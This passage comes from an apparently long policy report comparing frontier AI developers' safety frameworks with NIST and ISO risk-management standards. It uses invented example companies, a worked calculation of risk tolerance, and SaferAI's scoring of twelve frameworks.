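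Scarfone and colleagues also advise anyone making a mapping to state who it is for and why they would use it, give the reason for each match, and have other experts review a sample. A regulator could ask a developer for all of this without seeing anything confidential. The regulator should not accept a listing on NIST's website as a substitute. According to NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, staff check that a submission reflects the AI Risk Management Framework accurately, but a listing does not mean that either document fully covers the other, or that NIST endorses the document being mapped to the framework.

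### Incorporating a provision and conforming to it

A developer incorporates a provision when it makes the provision a commitment in its own framework, which anyone can check by reading the framework. It conforms to the provision only if it does what the provision requires. If Ashdown copied Map 1.5 into its framework but still set no tolerance, it would have incorporated the provision without conforming to it.

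A company can also incorporate a standard selectively. Burwell could adopt Map 1.5 but leave out NIST's sentence about ceasing development where catastrophic risks are present. The claim "we incorporate NIST's provisions on risk tolerance" would then be true of Map 1.5 but misleading about the rest.

A claim of conformity to a standard covers every applicable requirement, so one unmet requirement makes it false. How informative the claim is depends on the requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the official vocabulary for checking things against standards, defines a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated" and notes that it may be detailed or general. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, requires a company to have risk criteria. An auditor can ask to see them, and a company that has none does not conform.

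Even so, a company can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 with weak methods. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, points out that the standard's control on verification and validation directs organisations to define and document their measures but does not prescribe any. A company could therefore satisfy the control with a weak test, as long as it documented the test properly.

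### Why non-conformity with the NIST framework is hard to prove

A critic who wanted to prove that Burwell does not conform to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework would point to its absurd risk tolerance. Burwell could answer that it has determined and documented a tolerance, and that NIST leaves the level to the company. The critic could object that NIST asks for a "reasonable" tolerance, but Burwell considers its tolerance reasonable, and NIST provides no test to settle the disagreement.

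The critic turns to the Playbook, NIST's companion guide. Its *Map* section, which covers this subcategory, suggests identifying a maximum tolerance above which the organisation will not deploy a system. The guide also describes decisions on whether to go ahead as independent of anyone's "vested financial or reputational interests", and suggests that an organisation consider not proceeding if it finds the risks too difficult to map. This is much closer to what the critic wants, but Burwell does have a maximum tolerance, and the Playbook is voluntary.

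Even if Burwell lost the argument about Map 1.5, NIST would let it stop applying that subcategory. The critic would then have shown only that Burwell had not used an optional part of the framework.

The US Federal Trade Commission, which brings cases against companies that protect customers' data badly, has considered whether complying with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework would meet its expectations. It answered that "there's really no such thing as" complying with the framework, because the framework contains no specific requirements. NIST itself has acknowledged that the phrase "compliance with the Framework" can be confusing, since organisations use the document in so many ways. The same reasoning applies to NIST's AI framework, which also consists of outcomes to choose from.

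Narrower claims about the NIST framework are easy to disprove. "We have determined and documented our risk tolerance, as Map 1.5 describes" would be false if Ashdown said it. "We apply all 72 subcategories of version 1.0" is false if the company skips one. A developer that wants outsiders to be able to test its claim can name the version, list the subcategories it applies and publish its tolerance, though this gives up some of the freedom that NIST allows. Everyone would then be able to see Burwell's number, although the critic still could not prove that it was unreasonable.

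### What a certificate adds

In ISO/IEC vocabulary, a company that vouches for its own conformity makes a declaration. Certification must come from a third party that is independent of the company and has no interest as a user in what it checks. A consultant who acts for the company and under its control counts as part of the company, so Burwell could not turn its crosswalk into a certificate by paying such a consultant to sign it.

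A certificate applies only within its scope. Carrick can truthfully state that it is certified to ISO/IEC 42001, but a reader of its website might wrongly assume that the certificate covers how it builds its models. The excluded part may be the most important for catastrophic risk, because a model can acquire dangerous abilities in training, and a developer may use it internally for months before selling it to anyone. Carrick needed risk criteria only for its business products to get the certificate, so it may have none for deciding whether to train a more powerful model.

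A claim of certification can also become false after a company makes it, because the issuer can suspend the certificate, for all or part of its scope, or withdraw it if the company no longer meets the requirements. The claim therefore needs a date as well as a scope.

### Achieving the result

NIST says in the Playbook that risk tolerances inform decisions about whether to continue developing or deploying a system. By that measure, Denholm has done what Map 1.5 is for, at least for the risk of mass deaths, because it set a limit, found that a model exceeded it, and waited. Denholm is also unusual, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that safety frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically have no explicit quantitative risk thresholds.

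Denholm's claim is the most valuable of the six and the hardest to check. Nobody has accident records from which to calculate a one in 100,000 chance of an AI catastrophe, so Denholm's estimate depends on its staff's assumptions. A good safety record would do little to confirm the estimate. Even if the true risk were one in 100 a year, a thousand times Denholm's limit, there would be about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe.

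The ISO/IEC vocabulary distinguishes verification, which confirms that a claim about past events or results is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. An outsider with access to the records could verify that Denholm delayed its model and that the final estimate was below the limit. They could only validate the claim that the model will stay within the limit once millions of people are using it.

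| Claim | Ashdown | Burwell | Carrick | Denholm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the NIST framework | Yes | Yes | No, cites ISO/IEC 42001 | No |
| Maps its framework to Map 1.5 | No | Yes | No | No, but an outsider could |
| Incorporates Map 1.5 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Does what the text of Map 1.5 describes | No | Yes | For its business products | For mass deaths |
| Has a certificate | No | No | To ISO/IEC 42001, for its business products | No |
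| Keeps risk within a reasonable limit | Unknown | Unknown; its limit would not stop a dangerous model | Unknown for training | Yes for mass deaths, if its estimates are sound |

### Matching the text or achieving an equivalent result

Burwell does better than Denholm on most rows of the table, though most people would consider Denholm's models safer. Whether a regulator should count Denholm as aligned depends on whether alignment means matching a standard's text or achieving an equivalent result by other means.

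Supporters of matching the text can point out that outsiders can check it. Two auditors who look for a documented risk tolerance at Ashdown will both report that it has none. If equivalent results are enough, every developer can argue that its own method is just as good, using evidence that it collected and controls. Nobody can wait for a rare catastrophe to find out whether the developer was right, and procedures are among the few things an outsider can observe beforehand.

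A standard can also draw attention to things that a confident company has missed. Denholm has thought hard about one number, but if it worked through the NIST subcategories, it would have to consider how to respond to a previously unknown risk (Manage 2.3), how to switch off a system that misbehaves (Manage 2.4) and what to do if a supplier's software fails (Govern 6.2). If every company uses the same headings, a regulator can compare them without learning a new vocabulary each time.

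The case for equivalent results rests on the purpose of the standard, since NIST wrote Map 1.5 to help companies manage risk and not merely to have them document a number. A rule that prefers Burwell to Denholm rewards drafting, and it would encourage other developers to hire people who are good at crosswalks. Requiring a match with the text could also hold back a developer that finds a better method than its standard describes, which is likely because the field changes faster than standards do. NIST's position gives this side some support, since it intends its framework to be flexible and to add to an organisation's existing practices.

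Much of the disagreement depends on what outsiders can see. A regulator can judge whether Denholm's method is equivalent if it can examine Denholm's estimates and has staff who understand them. If it sees only published documents, it can't make that judgment and is safer relying on the standard's text. But the text protects the public only if it contains a demanding requirement, and Map 1.5 on its own does not, since Burwell met it with one sentence.

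A workable compromise is to let developers depart from a standard's text if they justify the departure. A developer would name the provision, describe what it does instead, and give evidence that its substitute is at least as strict. Where a standard lets the company set a limit, as NIST's does, the developer would have to publish the limit and defend it. Denholm would then have to write a few pages connecting its rule to Map 1.5 and explaining its estimates, and Burwell would have to explain why it considers a 50% chance of a million deaths reasonable.

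## Where frameworks and standards agree and differ

Real safety frameworks are harder to judge than those of Burwell and Denholm, because they match the standards at some steps and not at others. In October 2025, Ziosi and colleagues compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta step by step with existing standards, mainly ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894, ISO/IEC Guide 51 and ISO 14971. They did not examine ISO/IEC 42001 in detail, because risk management is only part of what it covers.

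Most of those frameworks have changed since. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, Google and Meta published new versions in April, and OpenAI added a document about its legal obligations in May. Some of the gaps have narrowed as a result, but the main one remains. The standards measure a risk by how severe and how likely the harm would be, while the frameworks mostly describe what a model can do.

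### Responsibilities

Under ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, top management is accountable for managing risk, and a separate oversight body checks that it does so. The separation matters because the people who decide on a launch usually want it to go ahead. Management should also provide enough staff and money for the work. In 2025, most corporate frameworks were vague about these resources or didn't mention them.

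At least two current company frameworks cover resources. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources". Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which the company announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), more specifically requires the Chief AI Officer to ensure that the Director of Alignment and Risk has enough people, money and computing power.

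The separation of roles is less complete. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which proposes practices for AI developers based on those of other industries, recommends that the executive in charge of the risk process should not also make the risk decisions. Anthropic's officer runs the process and also decides, with the chief executive, whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about the model. The two then share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body. The board and the trust have to approve the decision only if it depends heavily on a comparison with other developers' models. Meta's director carries out the assessments and, according to one passage, can also approve a model for release, though another passage calls for the Chief AI Officer's approval. In April, Google added a section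 on governance, which *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, describes as thin.

The frameworks go further than the standards on reporting problems and involving outsiders. Several companies have procedures for serious incidents. One of the controls in ISO/IEC 42001 addresses such incidents, but ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 do not explicitly do so. Anthropic's staff can report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously, and can choose a recipient who does not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. Some frameworks also provide for outside testing of models, which is rare in risk-management standards.

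Organisations that follow the standards should also continually assess whether their whole risk-management system is suitable and effective. In 2025, companies mostly promised to update their frameworks, which is a weaker commitment because a company can update a document without assessing whether it works. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* now commits the company to assessing the document's adequacy at least once a year. Anthropic commissions an outside review about as often, but the reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether those procedures kept risk low.

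### Risk criteria

When it sets its risk criteria, an organisation that follows ISO/IEC 23894 should decide how to define and measure consequences and likelihood, how to combine them into a level of risk, how to keep its measurements consistent, and how to account for several risks that occur together.

Campos and colleagues report, for example, that the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A failure is catastrophic if it would prevent the aircraft from continuing its flight and landing safely. At that limit, an aircraft that never stopped flying would have about one such failure every 114,000 years, and a fleet of 10,000 would have one about every eleven years. The regulator, rather than the manufacturers, chose this criterion, which states a severity, a probability and a unit of exposure (the flight hour).

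Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies mainly on capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. To set one, Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then defines the minimum capabilities the model would need. At that level, without safeguards, a model "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". The definition does not specify how much the risk rises, or from what baseline. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no probability or quantified severity attached to nearly identical wording in an earlier version.

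OpenAI has gone further on severity. The risks covered by its Frontier Governance Framework include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Its Preparedness Framework sets a much higher bar, with deaths in the thousands. OpenAI states that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But it has published neither these estimates nor the highest probability it would accept. It does publish three tiers for each area, based on what a model can do. A model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. The reader cannot tell whether that means one extra attack in ten years or in ten thousand.

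It is also unclear whether the second tier for weapons represents as much risk as the second tier for cyberattacks. Ziosi and colleagues raised this problem about tiered frameworks in general. It matters when a company with one team of safety engineers has two models at "tier 2" and needs to know which to deal with first.

Meta starts by listing catastrophic outcomes, then works out scenarios that could produce them and asks whether a model would "substantially contribute" to any scenario. This connects the threshold to severity, though "substantially" is a matter of judgement. Anthropic describes one of its thresholds very precisely. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model to develop and deploy a new biological or chemical weapon, when the team would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The weapon must be able to cause consequences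 at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The threshold specifies an ability and a severity, but no likelihood.

Developers had sensible reasons to build their frameworks around capabilities. A company can test what its model does before release, but the likelihood of an attack depends on people it doesn't know. A threshold fixed in advance also makes it harder for staff to talk themselves into a launch. The general standards set no comparable thresholds, so a company could follow ISO 31000 faithfully without deciding which model capabilities should stop a launch.

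General-purpose models also fit awkwardly with the way the standards set criteria. An organisation normally starts with its product's intended use and the setting in which people will use it. A model that writes poems, software and chemistry notes has no intended use in the sense that a medical pump does. Ziosi and colleagues suggest that developers start with their own internal use of the model, where they know the setting, and learn about outside uses through contracts and monitoring.

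### Identification

The standards describe how to look for risks, while most frameworks list risks that the company has already chosen. Under ISO 31000, the search should cover sources of risk, possible events, consequences for different groups of people, and the limits of what the organisation knows. Frameworks tend to leave out the last of these, even though they cover risks that nobody has experienced.

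OpenAI's Preparedness Framework adds a risk to its list only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm would be instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The measurability requirement is questionable because it excludes risks that cannot be measured, however serious they might be, whereas the NIST AI Risk Management Framework has organisations document them. Meta's current framework handles such risks better than OpenAI's does. It identifies some potentially catastrophic outcomes that need investigation now, although nobody can yet measure them rigorously enough to set a threshold.

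Meta also holds workshops with experts, including outside experts where relevant, to look for new outcomes and scenarios, and designs tests for any they find. The April version of Google's framework also has a section on identifying risks, which names sources Google uses, such as internal lists of risks and outside research. Google says it continues to look for further areas of severe risk. This is closer to the standards than a bare list, but the section describes the search only in general terms.

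Listing specific risks, as every major framework does, helps teams focus on weapons and cyberattacks from the start. A team that began with the annexes to ISO/IEC 23894 might spend weeks on data quality before considering pathogens. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that frameworks, unlike traditional risk management, also have to prepare for capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged.

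Campos and colleagues would keep the list and add open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model without confining themselves to known categories. In their example, which involves models that can read very long documents, a developer might have checked what its model learned about dangerous biology in training and concluded that it knew too little to help anyone. But the model may be able to help if a user gives it a stack of papers to read, so the earlier analysis no longer holds. Developers often mention red-teaming, but they use it both to discover new risks and to check whether safeguards work. Ziosi and colleagues ask them to say which they mean, since a test of safeguards against known attacks may find no new risks.

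### Analysis

ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 recommend combining several analysis techniques when an event is highly uncertain. Developers rely mainly on one technique, model evaluation, and have taken it much further than the standards have.

Google runs "early warning evaluations" and sets alert thresholds designed to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Its testers try to equip the model with the tools and extra computing power that people are likely to use with it. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of testing as a minimum, because users may later find ways to get more out of the same model. Guide 51 has detailed guidance on risk analysis but contains nothing like these early indicators.

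The standards are stricter about reusing evidence from similar products. ISO 14971 lets the maker of a medical device reuse a similar device's risk analysis only after systematically checking how the differences between the devices could affect hazardous situations. Meta selects a "reference class" of comparable models at the start of a project and uses it to anticipate risks and decide which safeguards might apply. This saves work, but Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether developers who make such comparisons check the differences systematically. The check seems at least as important for AI as for medical devices, because a new model may have abilities that its predecessors lacked.

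The analysis is supposed to end with an estimate of the level of risk, and the frameworks are weakest at this step. If a model answers 70% of a set of difficult virology questions correctly, someone still has to work out how many more people could carry out an attack as a result, and how many might die. Developers seldom explain how they estimate risk from a test score, or how they combine the results of several tests. OpenAI describes its decision on whether a model has reached a threshold as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

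In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. This weakens one of the main arguments for capability thresholds, that a company can measure capabilities objectively even if it can't measure risk.

### Evaluation

Many of the frameworks connect the result of a risk evaluation to a decision, which is a practical strength. Meta's 2025 framework, for example, linked its thresholds directly to stopping development, withholding a model or releasing it. ISO 31000 allows a wider range of responses, including doing nothing and analysing the risk further.

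Guide 51 includes a second risk evaluation after safeguards are in place. This was uncommon in the frameworks of 2025, though Microsoft's had it. Google has since adopted much the same sequence as Guide 51. In September 2025, it announced "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" (Google DeepMind, 2025), and the April 2026 version of its framework covers identifying risks, assessing them without safeguards, mitigating them, assessing the residual risk and deciding whether to accept it.

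Under the last heading, the auditor would find little that could serve as a criterion. If a model has reached a threshold for misuse, Google will deploy it externally once safeguards have brought the residual risk to "an acceptable level". Google lists considerations for this decision, such as how well the safeguards work and how widely it will release the model, but doesn't define what level is acceptable. It acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective because the science is still developing.

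One factor Google considers is whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. If so, Google reasons, its own model probably adds little risk. Even if that is true of each release, the total risk can keep growing when every developer compares its model with the least careful competitor's and finds its own contribution acceptable. Guide 51 bases tolerable risk on the values of society, not on what rivals are doing, so it would not support Google's reasoning without further argument.

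Anthropic limits the comparison but does not rule it out. For each threat, its Risk Reports must analyse the remaining risk in absolute terms, and the company must explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic announced that the reports would "quantify risk", but its policy does not list a probability among their required contents. GovAI considers the reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still depend largely on self-reporting.

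Some thresholds prevent this kind of drift by using a fixed baseline, which a competitor's careless release in 2026 wouldn't change. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with biological and chemical weapons to the help available from 2021 tools. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses a baseline of a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

### Treatment

The standards and the frameworks agree most closely on the purpose of risk treatment. ISO 31000 allows an organisation to share a risk through insurance or to accept it, but developers' frameworks focus on safeguards that make harm less likely or less severe. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) follows Guide 51 in covering only such measures, and excludes transferring or accepting a risk because neither reduces harm. In this respect the frameworks are closer to product-safety standards than to ISO 31000.

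Developers also know far more about the available safeguards. Their frameworks cover training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, protecting its weights (the files that contain the trained model) from theft, and releasing it in stages. ISO/IEC 23894 has little on any of these. ISO 31000 adds a procedure in which an organisation justifies its choice of treatment, plans how to carry it out, checks whether it worked, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and does more if it is not. In 2025, developers listed safeguards they might use but rarely explained how they would put them in place.

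Anthropic used to assign a fixed set of controls to each of its AI Safety Levels, which it modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. It now uses the levels only for the safeguards on existing models. For future capabilities, it found a list of controls "overly rigid" and instead recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models are safe. Google may likewise wait until a model reaches a threshold before choosing safeguards.

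Relying on an argument for safety instead of a fixed list of controls makes sense when nobody knows which safeguards will work against next year's models. But it makes checking harder, because an outsider has to understand the subject well enough to find a flaw in the argument, rather than just see whether a control is missing. When OpenAI accepts a residual risk, it records why, along with the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This is useful because a reviewer could check those conditions later without repeating the whole assessment.

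### From a risk tolerance to a capability threshold

Campos and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, propose a three-step method for connecting capability thresholds with severity and likelihood. Campos also co-wrote the comparison by Ziosi and colleagues, so the two works are not independent.

The first step is to set a risk tolerance, preferably as a probability and a severity over a period of time. Campos and colleagues think regulators should do this through a democratic process, as in aviation, and that developers should set and document their own tolerances until regulators do. If the severity is hard to quantify, a description will do for now. Their example is a limit of a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

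Second, the developer translates the tolerance into pairs of measurable indicators. A *key risk indicator* is a proxy for the danger, usually a model's score on a test. A *key control indicator* is a proxy for the strength of the safeguards, such as the share of attacks they block. Each pair forms a rule that when the risk indicator reaches a set value, the control indicator must reach a corresponding one. In a hypothetical example from Campos and colleagues, the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage must stay below 1%. To meet that limit, a model that solves 60% of Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, needs a specified level of protection against theft.

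Third, the developer puts safeguards in place that reach the required value. If it cannot, it stops development until it can.

Once a developer has set any two of the tolerance, the risk indicator and the control indicator, the third follows. A risk model links the three by describing, step by step, how a harm could happen, with an estimate for each step. Campos and colleagues suggest getting some of the estimates from a Delphi survey, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. The experts might say which hacking task an AI model would have to perform to raise by ten percentage points a criminal group's chance of getting malicious software into a large company. A test built from such tasks would indicate how much a model adds to real-world risk, which an ordinary benchmark score does not.

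Existing frameworks already contain rough versions of both indicators, since they pair capability thresholds with safeguards. But they do not publish a risk tolerance that would explain why a particular threshold calls for a particular safeguard.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 groups a year attempt a type of attack that would kill thousands of people if it succeeded. Each group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI, which would rise to 5 in 10,000 with a new model that had no safeguards. The developer's safeguards stop 95% of the added risk, and it tolerates at most one extra successful attack every 10,000 years.

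The calculation multiplies three things:

extra attacks per year = attempts × (chance with the model − chance without it) × share of added risk that gets past the safeguards

= 100 × (0.0005 − 0.0001) × 0.05 = 0.002

That is one extra attack in 500 years, which may sound reassuring but is 20 times the tolerance. The answer changes a great deal with the inputs:

| What changes | Extra attacks per year | One extra attack in | Compared with the tolerance |
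|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.002 | 500 years | 20 times |
| 10 attempts a year | 0.0002 | 5,000 years | 2 times |
| 1,000 attempts a year | 0.02 | 50 years | 200 times |
| Chance with the model is 2 in 10,000 | 0.0005 | 2,000 years | 5 times |
| Chance with the model is 50 in 10,000 | 0.0245 | 41 years | 245 times |
| Safeguards stop 99% | 0.0004 | 2,500 years | 4 times |
| Safeguards stop 80% | 0.008 | 125 years | 80 times |
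| All three favourable changes | 0.00001 | 100,000 years | One-tenth |
| All three unfavourable changes | 0.98 | About a year | 9,800 times |

With the original figures, the safeguards would have to stop 99.75% of the added risk to meet the tolerance. They would have to stop 99% if the model raised the chance of success only to 2 in 10,000, and about 99.98% if it raised the chance to 50 in 10,000. Campos and colleagues propose paired indicators of this kind, but a real developer would use a test score that experts had linked to the chance of success with the model, instead of the chance itself.

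A capability threshold concerns only one of the inputs, the chance of success with the model. Suppose two developers have equally capable models. One keeps its model behind the safeguards in the example. The other publishes the weights, and users remove the safeguards within a week. Both models are on the same side of any capability threshold, but the second adds 0.04 attacks a year, 20 times as many as the first.

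The tolerance must also specify a baseline. Even without AI, the 100 groups would succeed about once a century, which is already 100 times the limit, so the limit makes sense only for added risk. The size of that added risk depends on the baseline. Suppose a competitor has released a model without safeguards that raises the chance of success to 4 in 10,000. If the baseline includes that model, the new model adds 0.0005 attacks a year instead of 0.002, so its apparent risk falls by three-quarters even though the developer has improved nothing.

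### Whether anyone can estimate these probabilities

An obvious objection is that the inputs are guesses. Aviation engineers have records of how often parts fail. AI developers have no such records, and attackers, unlike parts, adapt to safeguards. In the table, favourable and unfavourable guesses give answers that differ by a factor of 98,000. A developer that wanted to release its model could choose inputs that put the estimated risk below the limit, and the result would look more scientific than admitting that the risk is unknown. A risk model also includes only the scenarios that somebody thought of, so the true total may be higher than the estimate even if every input is right.

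Developers have some support for treating their case as special. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) states that conventional risk management may be inadequate for some of the risks that frameworks address. Campos and colleagues concede that current methods cannot rigorously demonstrate that a given level of safeguards keeps risk below a tolerance. They add that the field lacks a detailed understanding of how advanced AI would cause harm.

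Their main reply is that a developer cannot avoid having a tolerance. When it releases a model with certain safeguards, it accepts whatever risk remains, and declining to estimate that risk does not reduce it. Most outsiders cannot see that the developer has accepted this risk.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) argues instead for numerical predictions because they can be proved wrong. If a developer predicts that its model will lead to fewer than ten additional successful cyberattacks in a year, people can check by counting attacks, whereas almost any later crime rate is compatible with a prediction that the model will not "significantly" increase cybercrime. The paper applies its method to cyberattacks, breaking each scenario into how often someone starts it, how likely it is to be completed, and how much harm would follow. Analysts can then look for evidence on each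 part separately and compare the result with risks in other industries.

For some parts, evidence exists or is fairly easy to get. A developer can test its safeguards. To show with 95% confidence that they stop at least 99.75% of attacks, testers would need about 1,200 attempts without a single success, assuming their attempts resemble real ones. That assumption is weak because real attackers will try things the testers did not, but the test would still expose safeguards that stop only 80%. Uplift studies can compare how far people get with and without a model, and NIST published draft guidance on them in November.

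The uncertainty is also less damaging if the developer reports a range. If the estimated risk exceeds the tolerance even with optimistic inputs, the developer should hold the model back, whatever the exact figure. If it is below the tolerance even with pessimistic inputs, the case for release is strong. The invented example falls between these two cases, so its developer can't honestly say that the model is within the tolerance.

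The standards do not always require a number, either. ISO 31000 allows an organisation to analyse risks in words, numbers or both, and Ziosi and colleagues ask developers to explain which they chose and why. A developer could write that its threshold marks the point at which an attack killing thousands would go from very unlikely to merely unlikely, and explain its reasons. That would be vague, but it would refer to both severity and likelihood, which most capability thresholds do not.

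The objection therefore holds against a single figure that a company offers as proof of safety. It is much weaker against a requirement to publish the inputs, their ranges and the evidence for each, because outsiders could then see where the guesswork is. In the example, the number of attempts has the widest range. A developer can't measure it in a laboratory, and police and intelligence agencies probably know more about it than any AI company does.

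## What developers claim and how their frameworks score

OpenAI mentions AI risk-management standards in one sentence of its Frontier Governance Framework, the document it published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements. It describes its approach to reducing risk as "informed by" emerging standards, and gives ISO 42001, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and "frontier safety laws" as examples. OpenAI doesn't specify a version or provision of any of them, and the document contains no crosswalk. This is a citation, the weakest of the six claims described above, and is much like the sentence in the invented Ashdown framework.

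OpenAI makes bolder claims about security, describing its information security and privacy programme as "aligned with" four more ISO standards: 27001 on managing information security, 27017 on cloud services, 27018 on personal data in the cloud, and 27701 on privacy. "Aligned" could mean conformity or something looser, but this matters less for ISO 27001, because OpenAI also lists certification to it among the ways it checks its controls. These standards are relevant to catastrophic risk where they help prevent model theft, but they don't help anyone decide whether a model is safe to release.

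Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes Anthropic as the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with California's AI safety law. Anthropic's announcement links the framework to that law and "other regulatory requirements", but does not name a risk-management standard. On a separate web page about its voluntary commitments, Anthropic reports an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its AI management system, and states that it works with NIST to strengthen the AI Risk Management Framework and has contributed to the Playbook.

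Helping to write a standard has no place on the scale of six claims, since a company could do so and then ignore the standard. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* similarly describes the company's part in various standards efforts, and presents its two frameworks as a way to turn broad commitments into practices that people can validate. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments ask companies to "contribute to and take into account" international standards. Both companies are contributing, but it is much harder for outsiders to see whether they take the standards into account.

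Developers also use the word "standard" for rules they wrote themselves. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic calls its own safeguards the "ASL-3 standard" and counts the policy among the industry's "voluntary standards". A claim that a model meets the ASL-3 standard therefore refers to Anthropic's own requirements and does not indicate whether the model meets any ISO or NIST standard.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* records narrower references in some other companies' 2025 frameworks. Google DeepMind linked its capability thresholds to a scale of security levels from RAND, a research institute. Amazon named a key-management service certified to FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. NIST also publishes that standard, so a company could truthfully advertise "NIST-certified" security without having consulted the AI Risk Management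 Framework. xAI wrote that it had implemented "appropriate information security standards" but did not name them.

| Developer | Statement | Subject | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | Approach "informed by" ISO 42001 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework | AI risk | Citation |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Programme "aligned with" ISO 27001, 27017, 27018 and 27701 | Security and privacy | Certification for ISO 27001; unclear for the others |
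| Anthropic, 2026 | Holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | AI management system | Certification |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Works with NIST on its AI Risk Management Framework | AI risk | None; a contribution to a standard |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Recommends RAND security levels for its thresholds | Theft of models | Close to incorporation, but as a recommendation |
| Amazon, 2025 | Uses a service certified to FIPS 140-2 Level 3 | Encryption keys | Certification of one component |
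| xAI, 2025 | Has "appropriate information security standards" | Security | Too vague to grade |

Microsoft drew up the crosswalk between the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 discussed earlier, but that table matches one standard to another, so it is not a claim about Microsoft's own safety framework.

### Testing a citation

OpenAI's "informed by" claim is nearly impossible to disprove, but an outsider can make some of the comparisons that OpenAI left out. The table below compares OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework with the parts of the NIST framework that matter most for catastrophic risk.

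| NIST provision | What OpenAI's document contains | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Map 1.5: determine and document risk tolerances | Residual risk must be within "acceptable levels", which the document does not state | Partial |
| Measure 2.6: residual risk stays within the tolerance | OpenAI does not deploy a model above acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce the risk enough | Close in wording |
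| Manage 1.1: decide whether to proceed | Approval for development, internal use and release depends on residual risk | Close |
| Measure 1.3: involve assessors who did not build the system | OpenAI "may solicit" outside input; an internal advisory group makes recommendations | Partial |
| Measure 1.1: document risks that nobody can yet measure | OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release | Close, for this risk |
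| NIST's introduction: cease development where catastrophic risks are present | The rule against proceeding covers deployment; the promise to halt development is in the Preparedness Framework | Partial |

The match is closer than "informed by" suggests. OpenAI could easily have published a table like this, which would have given readers specific claims to dispute. The table also shows that OpenAI hasn't disclosed what level of risk it accepts. Without that figure, nobody outside the company can tell whether it has kept its commitment not to deploy.

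### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is a much larger comparison by SaferAI, the non-profit whose staff also developed the method for linking risk tolerances to capability thresholds. Its researchers scored each of the twelve companies that had published frameworks after the Seoul summit on 65 criteria. For each score they published the relevant quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement, more than 100,000 words in all.

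The criteria fall under risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it does not mention the subject, 50% if it covers it moderately well with important gaps, and 100% if it could hardly do better. The researchers weighted the criteria by how important they judged each to be, then weighted the four groups equally. A promise that a company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" it.

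They left out model cards, research papers and everything else a company publishes. They reasoned that a paper may describe something a team did once, while a framework is a continuing commitment. The exclusion also stops large companies from gaining points simply by publishing more.

| Developer | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
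| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
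| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
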